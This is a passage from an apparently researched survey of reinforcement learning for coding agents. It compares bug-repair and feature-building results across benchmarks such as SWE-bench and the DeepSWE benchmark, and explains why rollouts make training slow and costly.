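| *MiMo-V2.6*, reinforcement | Qwen3.5-9B after imitation | Single harness | 3 | Yes | 61.1% | 66.2% |

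The starting models and harnesses differ too much for the last column to rank the training methods. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B, with an eighth of DeepSWE's parameters, scored higher than DeepSWE did after training. The harness can matter as much as the training. When Xiaomi ran the untrained Qwen3.5-9B in seven harnesses, its score ranged from 36.4% to 60.6%. Liu and colleagues also left out 17 of the 500 issues. They blocked access to the internet and to the repository's later history, which can only lower a score.

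It is fairer to compare the share of the starting model's failures that training removed. Reinforcement learning removed 23% of them for Golubev and colleagues, 25% for DeepSWE, and between 22% and 33% in the three runs by Liu and colleagues. By this measure, the 9-billion-parameter model's gain of 9.5 points is about as large as DeepSWE's gain of 19.2. The share was only 13% for Xiaomi's model, but that model had already learned from a teacher.

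Golubev and colleagues reached 35.7% after their first reinforcement learning stage and 39.0% after the second, but they tested the first model with a context limit of 65,000 tokens and the second with a limit of 131,000. Some of the 3.3-point gain may come from the longer context.

The three-point gap between training on unchanged and curated tasks is also weak evidence for curation. Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of the model to keep, and reserved SWE-Bench Pro for the final test. On the first release of Pro, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% after training on either set of tasks, up from 25.0% before training. On the second release, it scored 60.5% after training on unchanged tasks and 59.7% after training on curated ones. In a separate experiment, however, curated tasks gave better results on Verified than an equal number of rejected tasks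 in all five comparisons.

### Results from larger models

Several reports from 2026 measure reinforcement learning on larger open-weight models, mostly on newer benchmarks. Xiaomi used one of these, the DeepSWE benchmark, to track its two main models through training. It contains 113 long programming tasks and is unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name. The Qwen team at Alibaba, in *SWE-Universe* (2026), used SWE-bench Multilingual, which applies the SWE-bench format to several programming languages. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained an NVIDIA model that NVIDIA had already post-trained.

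| Model | Total parameters | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | DeepSWE benchmark | 58.4% | 72.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 310 billion | DeepSWE benchmark | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | DeepSWE benchmark | 27.9% | 32.6% |
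| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 72.8% |

The MiMo results isolate the effect of the reinforcement stage, but they don't show how much of it came from rewarding patches that pass repository tests. About two-thirds of the training tasks involved coding, and the rest covered areas such as web design, office tools and security. The reward also favoured the better-written patches among those that passed. The Qwen figure of 42.0% is the highest point on a training curve, so it slightly overstates performance.

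Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells the kind of training tasks they used, so they have a commercial interest in a good result. Even so, they report that the score on SWE-bench Verified stayed flat. The score on SWE-Bench Pro V2 rose by 5.2 points in each of two evaluations. The gain on the DeepSWE benchmark is uncertain, with a 95% interval from -0.7 to +9.8 points.

The gain also depended on reasoning effort. On tasks from repositories that Mehta and Chen had kept out of training, the model gained 8.6 points at medium effort, the setting used in training, but only 2.4 at full effort. At medium effort, the trained model solved 39.7% of tasks, more than the untrained model solved at full effort (35.4%). Training apparently taught the model, in part, to solve tasks with less reasoning.

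### Which part of the work improved?

To repair a bug, an agent must write commands that the harness accepts, find the fault, fix it, check the fix and submit it. A higher score could come from improvement at any of these steps.

Much of the early gain in the Nebius project came from learning to format commands correctly, because badly formatted commands were the starting model's main fault. Fine-tuning on successful sessions added nine points, but formatting alone contributed at most that much, because those sessions also contained good searches and repairs.

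Agents' formatting can also get worse again during reinforcement learning. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs on their 160 test tasks, the success rate rose to 74.5%, then began to collapse after about 40 passes through the tasks, as format errors appeared. The collapse didn't happen when they stopped rewarding malformed commands that the software had repaired.

There is less evidence about submission. On a sample of 50 issues, Golubev and colleagues found that sessions grew longer during the second stage and more of them ended with a `submit` command. They take this as a sign of longer and more complex reasoning. But they had just doubled the number of turns allowed, which would let more sessions finish even if the agent had learned nothing.

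The evidence that agents get better at finding the fault is mostly anecdotal. Together AI gives the anecdote that DeepSWE wrote around 2,000 tokens of reasoning in a step where it looked for the cause of a bug or planned the fix, but only 100 to 200 when it searched for a word or scrolled through a file. Together AI doesn't report counts from before and after training.

Mehta and Chen looked at failures more systematically. They chose 30 tasks that the untrained Nemotron model had failed in every attempt and the trained model had solved at least once. They then had Claude models compare the sessions. In 13 tasks, the untrained model had dropped or misread a requirement. In eight, it had checked its work but missed the error, and in five it had broken something that used to work. The other four failures had various causes. In a second reading, Claude gave the same cause for 23 of the 30 tasks.

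Failure to find the fault isn't among the main causes. This suggests training helped a strong model mainly with understanding the request and checking the result. However, the sample contains only tasks that the trained model solved, so it excludes any fault that neither version could find.

Testing is where the change in behaviour is easiest to count. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the share of attempts in which the Nemotron model created its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6%. The share in which it ran tests after its last edit rose from 83.9% to 91.9%. One of the tasks, from the chat program Element Web, shows how this can help:

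1. The program had to read login settings stored under a new, stable name. Both versions of the model looked the name up through a constant in a library.
2. The constant actually contained an older name, so the lookup found nothing.
3. The untrained model ran the existing tests, none of which used the new settings, and reported that the change worked. Two hidden tests failed.
4. The trained model wrote a temporary test with the new name. The test failed, and a line of logging showed the old name.
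5. It read the library's code, made the program look under both names, and deleted the test once it passed.

Together AI reports similar behaviour in DeepSWE, also based on selected examples. After fixing a bug, the agent would come up with unusual inputs, write a script to try them, and look for existing tests that the change might have broken.

Reinforcement learning can improve test writing when it targets that skill. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained a separate agent to write a test that fails on the faulty code and passes with the developers' fix. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 39.6% after imitation learning and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. But more testing doesn't necessarily help a coding agent solve more tasks. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the untrained Nemotron model created a test or scratch file in 82.6% of attempts, yet solved only 27.9% of the tasks.

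### Is it better to imitate a stronger model?

When DeepSWE came out in July 2025, it scored higher than several agents that had imitated stronger models, and Together AI presented this as a success for reinforcement learning alone. The starting scores that Golubev and colleagues collected make the comparison less favourable:

| Agent (2025) | Starting model | Training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
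| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement | 23.0% | 42.2% | 19.2 |
| SWE-agent-LM | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | 14.3% | 40.2% | 25.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | 6.4% | 38.0% | 31.6 |
| R2EGym-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | 7.0% | 34.4% | 27.4 |

The three models trained by imitation gained more points than DeepSWE, but they started from an older, weaker model. Their low starting scores probably reflect many formatting errors, which imitation easily corrects, so the larger gains don't prove that imitation is the better method.

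Later results with DeepSWE's own starting model, Qwen3-32B, are more informative. *daVinci-Env* (2026) lists two agents trained from that model by imitation. SWE-Lego scored 52.6% and CoderForge 59.4%, 10 and 17 points above DeepSWE. Imitation also raised the score of the Scale-SWE agent, which uses a model of similar size, from 22.0% to 64.0%. These agents used a different harness and had newer teachers and more data, and a modern reinforcement recipe might also get more out of Qwen3-32B. Even so, a developer with access to a much stronger model would probably do better to start with imitation.

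Reinforcement can then add something on top. *SWE-Master* took a 32-billion-parameter model from 57.8% after imitation to 61.4% after reinforcement. Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model shows that the contribution of each stage depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
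| Xiaomi's own coding benchmark | 19.5% | 51.6% | 59.9% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained on Verified but only 3.0 of the 15.6 points gained on Pro, so either benchmark alone would be misleading about which training stage matters.

Imitation also makes reinforcement easier to begin. In *ExecCritic*, the reward stayed low and unsteady when reinforcement started from the original model, but it rose steadily after imitation had taught the agent how to explore a repository and submit its work. Together AI, however, trained four versions of Qwen3-32B on sessions from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, and none improved during 100 iterations of reinforcement. Its developers list this among experiments that didn't work and warn against generalising from it. *SWE-Master* and Xiaomi both succeeded with the same order of training, so the problem was probably the particular models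 or settings.

The developers of the strongest models don't have this choice, because they have no stronger model to imitate.

### New solutions or more reliable ones?

Training could raise pass@1 without enabling the model to solve any new bugs. Suppose the model solves the page-counting bug in 25% of attempts, and training raises this to 75%. Pass@1 triples, but pass@10 hardly changes, because the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, $1-(1-p)^{10}$, was already 94%. Some research on mathematics has found that the original model matches the trained one when both are given enough attempts, which suggests that training only made solutions the model could already find more likely.

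Golubev and colleagues measured both quantities at every stage:

| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first reinforcement stage | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second reinforcement stage | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The final agent solved more issues in one attempt than the starting model solved in ten. If training had only made the model more reliable on issues it could already solve within ten attempts, pass@1 could not have risen above the starting model's pass@10 of 31.0%. The starting model may have understood some of the newly fixed bugs but failed to fix them because it formatted commands badly. Comparing with the fine-tuned model instead mostly avoids this problem, and reinforcement learning still added 15.4 points to pass@10, nearly as much as the 18.5 it added to pass@1.

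In the same harness, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had the same pass@10 as the final Nebius agent, 58.4%, but a pass@1 of only 22.8%. It could solve as many of the issues given ten attempts, but was much less reliable on a single attempt.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports pass@8 on SWE-bench Verified for two smaller models. Imitation raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 21.9% to 30.4%, and reinforcement then raised it to 33.3%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, imitation raised the score from 27.0% to 36.7%, and reinforcement raised it to 42.6%. Here reinforcement also widened the range of issues the models could solve, but by less than imitation did.

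Cursor found that average performance and best-of-K performance (the best result among several attempts) both rose as it trained Composer 2. It concludes that reinforcement learning did more than make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Two studies of other multi-turn tasks had similar results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained model kept outperforming the original as the number of attempts grew. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), which studied tool use, found that the gap widened with more attempts.

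The agents may have improved without acquiring skills the original model lacked entirely. The tool-use study found that training favoured strategies the original model already used, particularly ones that made better use of the information it retrieved. A long session needs many good decisions in a row, so making each one somewhat more likely can make a whole solution far more likely.

Whether training appears to let an agent fix new bugs also depends on the number of attempts. If training raises the chance of fixing a bug from 0.5% to 20% per attempt, the chance of fixing it at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10) rises from 5% to 89%, but the original model would have had a 99% chance in 1,000 attempts. A fix that turns up once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who wants a bug fixed, especially without a reliable way to recognise it. In this practical sense, the Nebius and Cursor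 results show agents fixing bugs they could not fix before training.

### Picking one patch out of sixteen

Together AI's headline figure of 59% for DeepSWE comes from making 16 attempts at each issue and submitting one of the patches. Training raised the score from 23.0% to 42.2%, and selecting among the patches added the other 16.8 points. The selection combines a language model trained to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones with a set of tests that another model writes for the issue. At least one of the 16 patches was correct for 71.0% of issues, so the selection missed a correct patch on 12% of all issues. Eight attempts were enough for most of the gain from selection, giving 57.9%.

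Choosing the best of several attempts can replace some of the gain from reinforcement learning. With a single attempt, the *SWE-Master* agent scored 3.6 points higher after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. When the developers chose among eight attempts, the two versions scored 70.8% and 70.2%, respectively. One would expect this if reinforcement learning had mainly made the agent more reliable, because extra attempts can make up for lower reliability. However, the user pays for those attempts on every task, whereas the developer pays for training once.

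### Where the leading models stand

In October 2026, *MiMo-V2.6* published these results on the DeepSWE benchmark:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 73.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 71.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 70.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 67.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi's previous model) | 19.0% |

There are only 113 tasks, so the differences among the top four mean little. Anthropic and OpenAI already had newer models by November, when Mehta and Chen used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to grade answers. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has less room for improvement, since Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 92.1% of it after Mehta and Chen trained the model.

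The comparison has only final scores for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, which don't show how much reinforcement learning on repository tasks contributed. Open-weight developers describe their training in more detail, but describing the stages doesn't show how much each one contributed. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) credits large-scale reinforcement learning for a score of 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and *SWE-Universe* reports 75.3% for the Qwen team's flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, after reinforcement learning on repository tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour, in that order. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives software engineering a separate reinforcement learning stage because its slow sessions would hold up training on shorter tasks.

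Cursor trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 by continuing its pretraining on code and then applying reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score rose from 65.1% to 73.7% in Cursor's harness, but Kimi's developers had reported 73.0% for the original model in their own harness.

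It may not be possible to divide such a gain between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. In an experiment with a smaller model, Cursor varied the amount of continued pretraining and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that had become better at predicting code during pretraining earned more reward during reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the pretraining.

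Xiaomi's figures give the clearest breakdown of gains by training stage for a model near the top. On the DeepSWE benchmark, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0%, while the new Pro model scored 58.4% before reinforcement learning and reached 72.6% during it. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement over the previous model came before reinforcement learning started. However, the earlier training included many recorded agent sessions. If models that had already been through reinforcement learning produced some of those sessions, reinforcement learning contributed more than the last 14 points.

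## Does the training also help agents build features?

Several studies from 2026 found that reinforcement learning also makes agents better at building features. The evidence is much more limited than for bug repair, partly because features are harder to turn into tasks that a program can grade.

Suppose a user of the online catalogue with the page-counting bug now asks for something new: "Let visitors choose how many results they see on each page." A developer could add a menu with three sizes, read a number from the web address, or save the choice in the visitor's account. Any of these would satisfy the user. The project's developers choose the web address, and their tests include this one:

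```python
def test_huge_page_size():
    assert clean_page_size("5000") == 100
```

The tests require a function named `clean_page_size` that stops at 100 results, but the request mentions neither detail, so an agent's version could work correctly and still fail. Bug fixes have this problem less often because they usually repair a function that already exists.

Some benchmarks solve this problem by including more detail in the prompt. *FeatureBench* (2026) states the interface that the new code must provide, whether the agent adds the feature to an existing codebase or builds it from scratch. SWE-Bench Pro lists the required names. Cursor objects that such explicit prompts are unnatural because they remove the work of interpreting a vague request.

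Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions. Its median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Yet the median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

CursorBench covers more than features, though. Cursor lists the tasks in version 3.0 as edits, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and bug fixes. One task is a short complaint that a job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to trace this through the code and production logs to a fault in the tool that translates the program before it runs. CursorBench therefore tests large or vaguely described work in general.

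### Composer 2

Composer 2 is the best-documented agent trained to build features. Cursor chose its training tasks to match what users most commonly ask for, including work that popular benchmarks leave out. Later in training, Cursor increased the share of harder tasks, judging difficulty by signs such as how many turns and how much reasoning the agent had needed.

The reward favours concise code and good engineering practice as well as correctness. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and penalises habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It added some of these rewards during training, after noticing new behaviour. At one point the agent began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at another it used the terminal for everything instead of its other tools. Neither habit would make a test fail, but the user has to read and maintain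 the code, which matters more for 181 lines of code than for seven.

Large changes also fill the agent's context, so Composer 2 relies on the trained summaries described earlier. On hard tasks it often writes several. These summaries led to fewer errors than compressing the history with a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor later released a revised benchmark with extra tasks such as planning and code review:

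| Model | CursorBench 3.0 | CursorBench 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 31.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | – | 52.7% |

Continued pretraining may account for part of the 25-point gain, but the score also rose steadily during the reinforcement learning stage.

Another difficulty is that Cursor owns the benchmark. Its engineers' sessions supply the tasks, and Composer 2 trained in the test harness, which was new to Kimi K2.5. An unfamiliar harness can change a model's score considerably, as Kimi K2.5's two scores on SWE-bench Multilingual showed. Outsiders also can't easily check CursorBench results, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, takes its scores from Cursor's public leaderboard.

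Still, Cursor's own model does not always score highest on the benchmark. In the same comparison, Cursor reported a higher score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%) than for Composer 2. Kimi K2.7 Code, a later model from the developer of Kimi K2.5, matches Composer 2 on version 3.1 of the benchmark but costs more than three times as much per task.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to make feature tasks for training. An agent deletes a feature from a well-tested codebase while keeping the rest working. The model in training then rebuilds the feature, and the feature's tests provide the reward. Composer 2.5 has the same base model as Composer 2 but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, including this kind. Its training also used other new methods, and Cursor gives no separate result for the feature tasks.

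### Deleting a feature and having the model rebuild it

In *SWE-Dev*, Du, Cai and colleagues (2025) had already made 14,000 training tasks by deleting code from Python packages. They recorded which functions each test file called, removed the central ones, and had GPT-4o help write a description of what was missing. The average task requires writing 190 lines of code across three files.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with PPO on 2,000 of these tasks. In the hard tasks, the tests exercise chains of function calls at least three layers deep.

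| Training | Easy, pass@1 | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Imitation, 2,000 tasks | 27.1% | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| PPO, 2,000 tasks | 28.3% | 12.3% | 14.3% |
| Imitation, larger training set | 36.9% | 18.9% | – |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled pass@3 on the hard tasks and slightly lowered it on the easy ones. Du and colleagues conclude that it hardly affects pass@3, but that is true only of the easy tasks. PPO also beat imitation when both were trained on the same number of tasks, though imitation with more data did better than PPO.

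This experiment provides little evidence about coding agents because the model received the relevant code and wrote its answer in one turn, without running anything. The best agent that Du and colleagues tested solved 56.4% of the hard tasks, while the best model answering in one turn solved 22.5%.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, trained an agent on deleted functionality. Their pipeline, developed at Xiaomi, needs only source code. An agent finds program behaviour that a user can observe, such as a command's output, removes the code that produces it, and writes a description of the required behaviour. The pipeline runs the original code to get the expected results for the tests.

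An agent then reviews every test for requirements that the description doesn't support. A test may require a certain type of error, for instance, but not its exact wording. The `clean_page_size` test would be kept only if the description gave both the function's name and the limit of 100. The pipeline also reviews four attempts at each task to see whether the tests accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. It drops tasks that a strong model always or never solves. That left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases, with a median solution of 142 lines.

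Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and 32 attempts per task, then tested it on the DeepSWE benchmark. The benchmark's 113 tasks involve building original features in existing repositories, and the reference solutions add 668 lines on average (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*).

| Training tasks | DeepSWE benchmark |
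|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% |

Training on 8,000 unfiltered tasks did no better than training on 1,000 filtered ones. One percentage point is about one task in this comparison, so the smaller gaps could be chance. But the full filtered set also beat the unfiltered one by 4.5 points on 200 tasks that Ye and colleagues had kept out of training. Faulty tests appear to be a serious obstacle to training agents to build features.

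Late in training, the agent also made about 40 searches and file reads before its first edit, up from 27 early on, and ran a wider variety of checks after its last edit. When it wrote and ran its own checks, its pass rate was 4.2 percentage points higher than in other attempts at the same task, although this doesn't prove that the checks caused the difference.

Deletion has a drawback for teaching design. The remaining code was written to work with the deleted feature, so it may still contain hints about where the feature belongs and how it should connect to the rest. A developer who adds adjustable page sizes to the catalogue for the first time has to decide both without those hints.

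### Nineteen requirements out of twenty

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen used newly written requests instead. Like the earlier study of Nemotron, their experiment comes from Surge AI, which sells such tasks. Experts wrote 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. Each repository request lists its requirements in detail, including exact interfaces and what must stay the same. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on these tasks for about one pass, using only reinforcement learning.

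The trained model scored 43.4% on the DeepSWE benchmark. The untrained model scored 31.0% on the public leaderboard, but 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it. The gain is between 14 and 19 tasks, based on a single run of the trained model. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%.

The untrained model had often come close. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of its failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. In one task with 20 requirements, the new code had to provide an object with two methods, `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The untrained model wrote them as functions outside the object. It failed the task with 121 of the 137 tests passed, while the trained model passed all 137.

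The reward gives credit for such partial success:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any pass-to-pass test fails,} \\ \text{share of fail-to-pass tests passed} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In training, an attempt like the untrained model's would earn 121/137, or 0.88. An attempt that built the whole feature but broke one existing function would earn 0, so the agent can't gain reward by breaking existing behaviour to add new behaviour.

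The case for partial credit is stronger for building features than for small repairs. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 requirements right 90% of the time, independently. It would complete all 20 in only 12% of its attempts, and about 35% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so a pass-or-fail reward would give it nothing to learn from in those groups. But Mehta and colleagues didn't train a version with a pass-or-fail reward alone. Ye and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward and gained 11.7 points on the same benchmark, so partial credit isn't essential, at least with 32 attempts per task.

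The previous section's results for Xiaomi's newer models are further evidence from the same benchmark.

### Building a whole program

Training on small tasks can improve an agent's work on much larger ones. In ProgramBench, an agent must build an entire program. After training on CodeMidas tasks, MiMo-V2.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 21.5% of the programs, up from 4.5%. Its average session also fell from 155 turns to 123, even though it read more code.

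The tasks in SWE-Marathon involve building complete systems, such as a copy of a software library or a commercial product. Experts estimate that some would take a person up to 400 hours. Kimi K2.7 Code solved one of the 20 tasks before Surge AI's training and five afterwards, but with so few tasks, the improvement could be luck. One task was to write a program that decompresses files, with no working decompressor available for comparison. The trained model first wrote a compressor, so that it could compress its own test files and check that its decompressor restored them correctly.

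Alibaba trained its Qwen 3.8 model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, directly on building repositories from written specifications. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *QWENGYRE* that the model's score on NL2RepoBench, a benchmark of such tasks, rose from 52.5% to 58.5% after 48 training steps. During training, another Qwen model scored the code using independently written tests. If an attempt ran out of time, the grader could still give credit for the finished work, because scoring every unfinished program 0 would hide large differences in progress.

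### Work that tests can't measure

Tests are a poor reward for some large changes. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), agents must move a whole repository to different underlying technology without changing its behaviour. All the tests pass before the agent starts, so an agent that does nothing could get a perfect score on the tests alone. The benchmark therefore checks that the new technology has replaced the old before it runs the tests. Six coding agents then spend an hour each looking for changes in behaviour that the tests miss. A training reward for this work would need something like the first check, because no test goes from failing to passing.

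*FeatureArc* (2026) gives the agent a series of feature requests, and the agent builds each feature on the code it wrote for the previous one. A clumsy design can pass the current feature's tests but make the next feature much harder to add, and a reward given after a single feature can't measure that added difficulty.

### How much thinner is the evidence?

There is less evidence for features than for bug repair, where several groups measured the same kind of training on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, some with repeated attempts at each issue. The main evidence for features is a benchmark of 113 tasks, and the results for whole programs come from one trained model per benchmark. The agent results all come from companies that develop the models or sell training tasks. It is unclear whether training lets agents build features that they could never build before, because the only comparison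 of pass@1 with pass@k on feature tasks is Du and colleagues' experiment with a small model that couldn't run code.

Neither Ye and colleagues nor Mehta and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same number of ordinary bug repairs, so their agents may have improved from practice at building features or from practice at long coding sessions of any kind.

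## Why does training take so long, and what does it cost?

Most of the training time goes into generating attempts, a phase known as the rollout. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks. The rollout took 81.8% of the total time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as the weight updates. Each attempt is slow because its steps have to happen in order, and each update usually has to wait for many attempts to finish.

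### The delays in one attempt

For an attempt with $n$ turns, the total time is

$$T = T_{\text{start}} + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(q_t + r_t + w_t + c_t\big) + T_{\text{tests}}.$$

$T_{\text{start}}$ is the time to start the container, and $T_{\text{tests}}$ is the time to run the final tests. In turn $t$, the request may first wait in a queue on the model's server ($q_t$). The model then reads the new text ($r_t$) and writes its reasoning and command ($w_t$), and the sandbox runs the command ($c_t$). Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, use a similar sum without $T_{\text{start}}$ and $T_{\text{tests}}$. They point out that ordinary software treats every turn as a new request, so a session with many turns queues many times.

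Containers start slowly when the machine has to download the files they need, so Together AI copied these files to local disks in advance. DeepSWE's final run started 512 containers at once for each update, and other experiments running in parallel brought the total into the thousands. This overloaded and eventually crashed Docker, the program that managed the containers.

Reading the history takes longer as a session goes on, because the output of every command is added to it. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the history of a long session at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. To avoid rereading it, the server keeps the model's intermediate results in GPU memory, in the KV cache. If each of 40 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 40,000 tokens in total with the cache and 820,000 without it. But the cache for one long session can grow to tens of gigabytes. When the memory is full, the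 server has to discard some of the cached results, and the model must reread the histories of the affected sessions.

Liu and colleagues' software distributed work unevenly across their six inference engines (copies of the model that generate text). One engine had 186 requests at once, while the others had 8. On the crowded engine, the share of text already in the cache fell from 96% to 57%. In this configuration, the training GPUs waited an average of 18.8 minutes for each batch and then took about 3 minutes to compute the update.

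A model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. When it reads a test log, all the tokens already exist, so the GPU can process thousands of them together. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so it must produce them one at a time. In a stretch of training that Zhu and colleagues examined, reading accounted for 97% of the tokens but only 26% of the time, so a written token took about 80 times as long as a read one.

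Many sessions share each GPU, so processing command output for one session can also interrupt token generation for the others. *Pacemaker* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,904 of these interruptions per update when profiling a 124-billion-parameter model on software tasks.

A text search may take a fraction of a second, while a test suite may take several minutes. Liu and colleagues stop any command that runs longer than 60 seconds. In a ten-minute recording with more than 200 attempts running, their sandboxes together never used more than about 50 processor cores, or an average of a quarter of a core each. Most sandboxes were probably waiting for the model.

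The final tests are often short. In SWE-MILE, tests of unfinished work took 7.3 seconds on average, but DeepSWE allowed up to five minutes. The tests run on CPUs, so they can leave the GPUs idle. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded large drops in GPU use while containers were starting or tests were running. Their software limited how many attempts ran at once, and each attempt held its slot until its tests finished.

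### Why the turns have to wait for each other

In the page-counting bug, the agent can't open the right file until the search finds it, and it adds `max(1, ...)` only after an empty search returns 0. The model could guess these outputs and continue writing, but it would be working on a program it hadn't examined. Commands can also change the sandbox, so running them in a different order could give different results.

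An agent can issue independent commands in the same turn, such as requests to read two files, and Composer 2 learned to do this during training. This reduces the number of turns, but each turn still depends on the results of the previous one, so a session of 100 turns averaging five seconds each takes more than eight minutes, however many machines are available.

Separate attempts don't depend on each other, so hundreds can run at once. This lets training systems use their GPUs efficiently, but how long a batch takes then depends on its slowest attempts.

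### One slow attempt, then one slow group

GRPO can't calculate any advantages until every attempt in the group has a score. In a trace from Qu and colleagues, seven of the eight attempts at a task finished within 148 seconds, and the eighth took 470. If nothing else had used the slots freed by the first seven, at least about 60% of the group's capacity would have been idle over those 470 seconds.

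Such a slow attempt is called a straggler. Even uncommon stragglers delay many groups. If each attempt has a 95% chance of finishing by some deadline, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight finish is

$$0.95^8 = 0.66.$$

So one attempt in twenty is late, but one group in three is. A batch of 64 groups has 512 attempts, which makes the problem much worse:

| Chance that one attempt is on time | All 8 in a group | All 512 in a batch |
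|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 60% |

Even if only one attempt in a thousand is late, 40% of batches have to wait for at least one.

Attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, since a hard bug tends to slow all of them. When the slow attempts are concentrated in a few groups, fewer groups are late than the formula predicts. Xu and colleagues observed that attempts in a group take similar numbers of turns, and their software uses this to estimate an attempt's length. Zhang and colleagues, however, found large differences between attempts at the same task. For example, one attempt may pass its first test while another fails and needs several rounds of corrections. The trace with the 470-second straggler also shows a large difference within one group. The 66% is therefore better understood as an illustration than a forecast.

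Ordinary batch training then has to wait a second time, for the slowest group. In the batch that Qu and colleagues recorded, 48 of the 64 groups were complete after 314 seconds. The last 16 took another 187 seconds, so 37% of the rollout time was spent waiting for a quarter of the groups. The number of groups ready for training also depends on how the finished attempts are distributed. For example, 56 finished attempts could make up seven full groups, all ready, or be spread over eight groups that each lack one attempt, leaving none ready.

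Zhang and colleagues measured completion times during agent training and found that the longest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. They profiled coding agents on programming contest problems, so the spread may be different for repository work.

Golubev and colleagues used the simplest arrangement, in which no update starts until the tests for every attempt in the iteration have finished. In their first stage, updates had to wait for the slowest of 3,000 attempts. They identified these stragglers as the main drawback but accepted the delay to keep the training data up to date. Asynchronous training, which the next section covers, avoids some of this waiting by generating new attempts during the updates.

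### Why more GPUs help less than expected

Zhu and colleagues increased the number of GPUs for the rollout from 16 to 32 while keeping the batch the same size. Doubling the GPUs shortened the rollout by only 19%:

| GPUs for the rollout | Rollout time compared with 16 GPUs |
|---|---|
| 16 | 100% |
| 24 | 90% |
| 32 | 81% |

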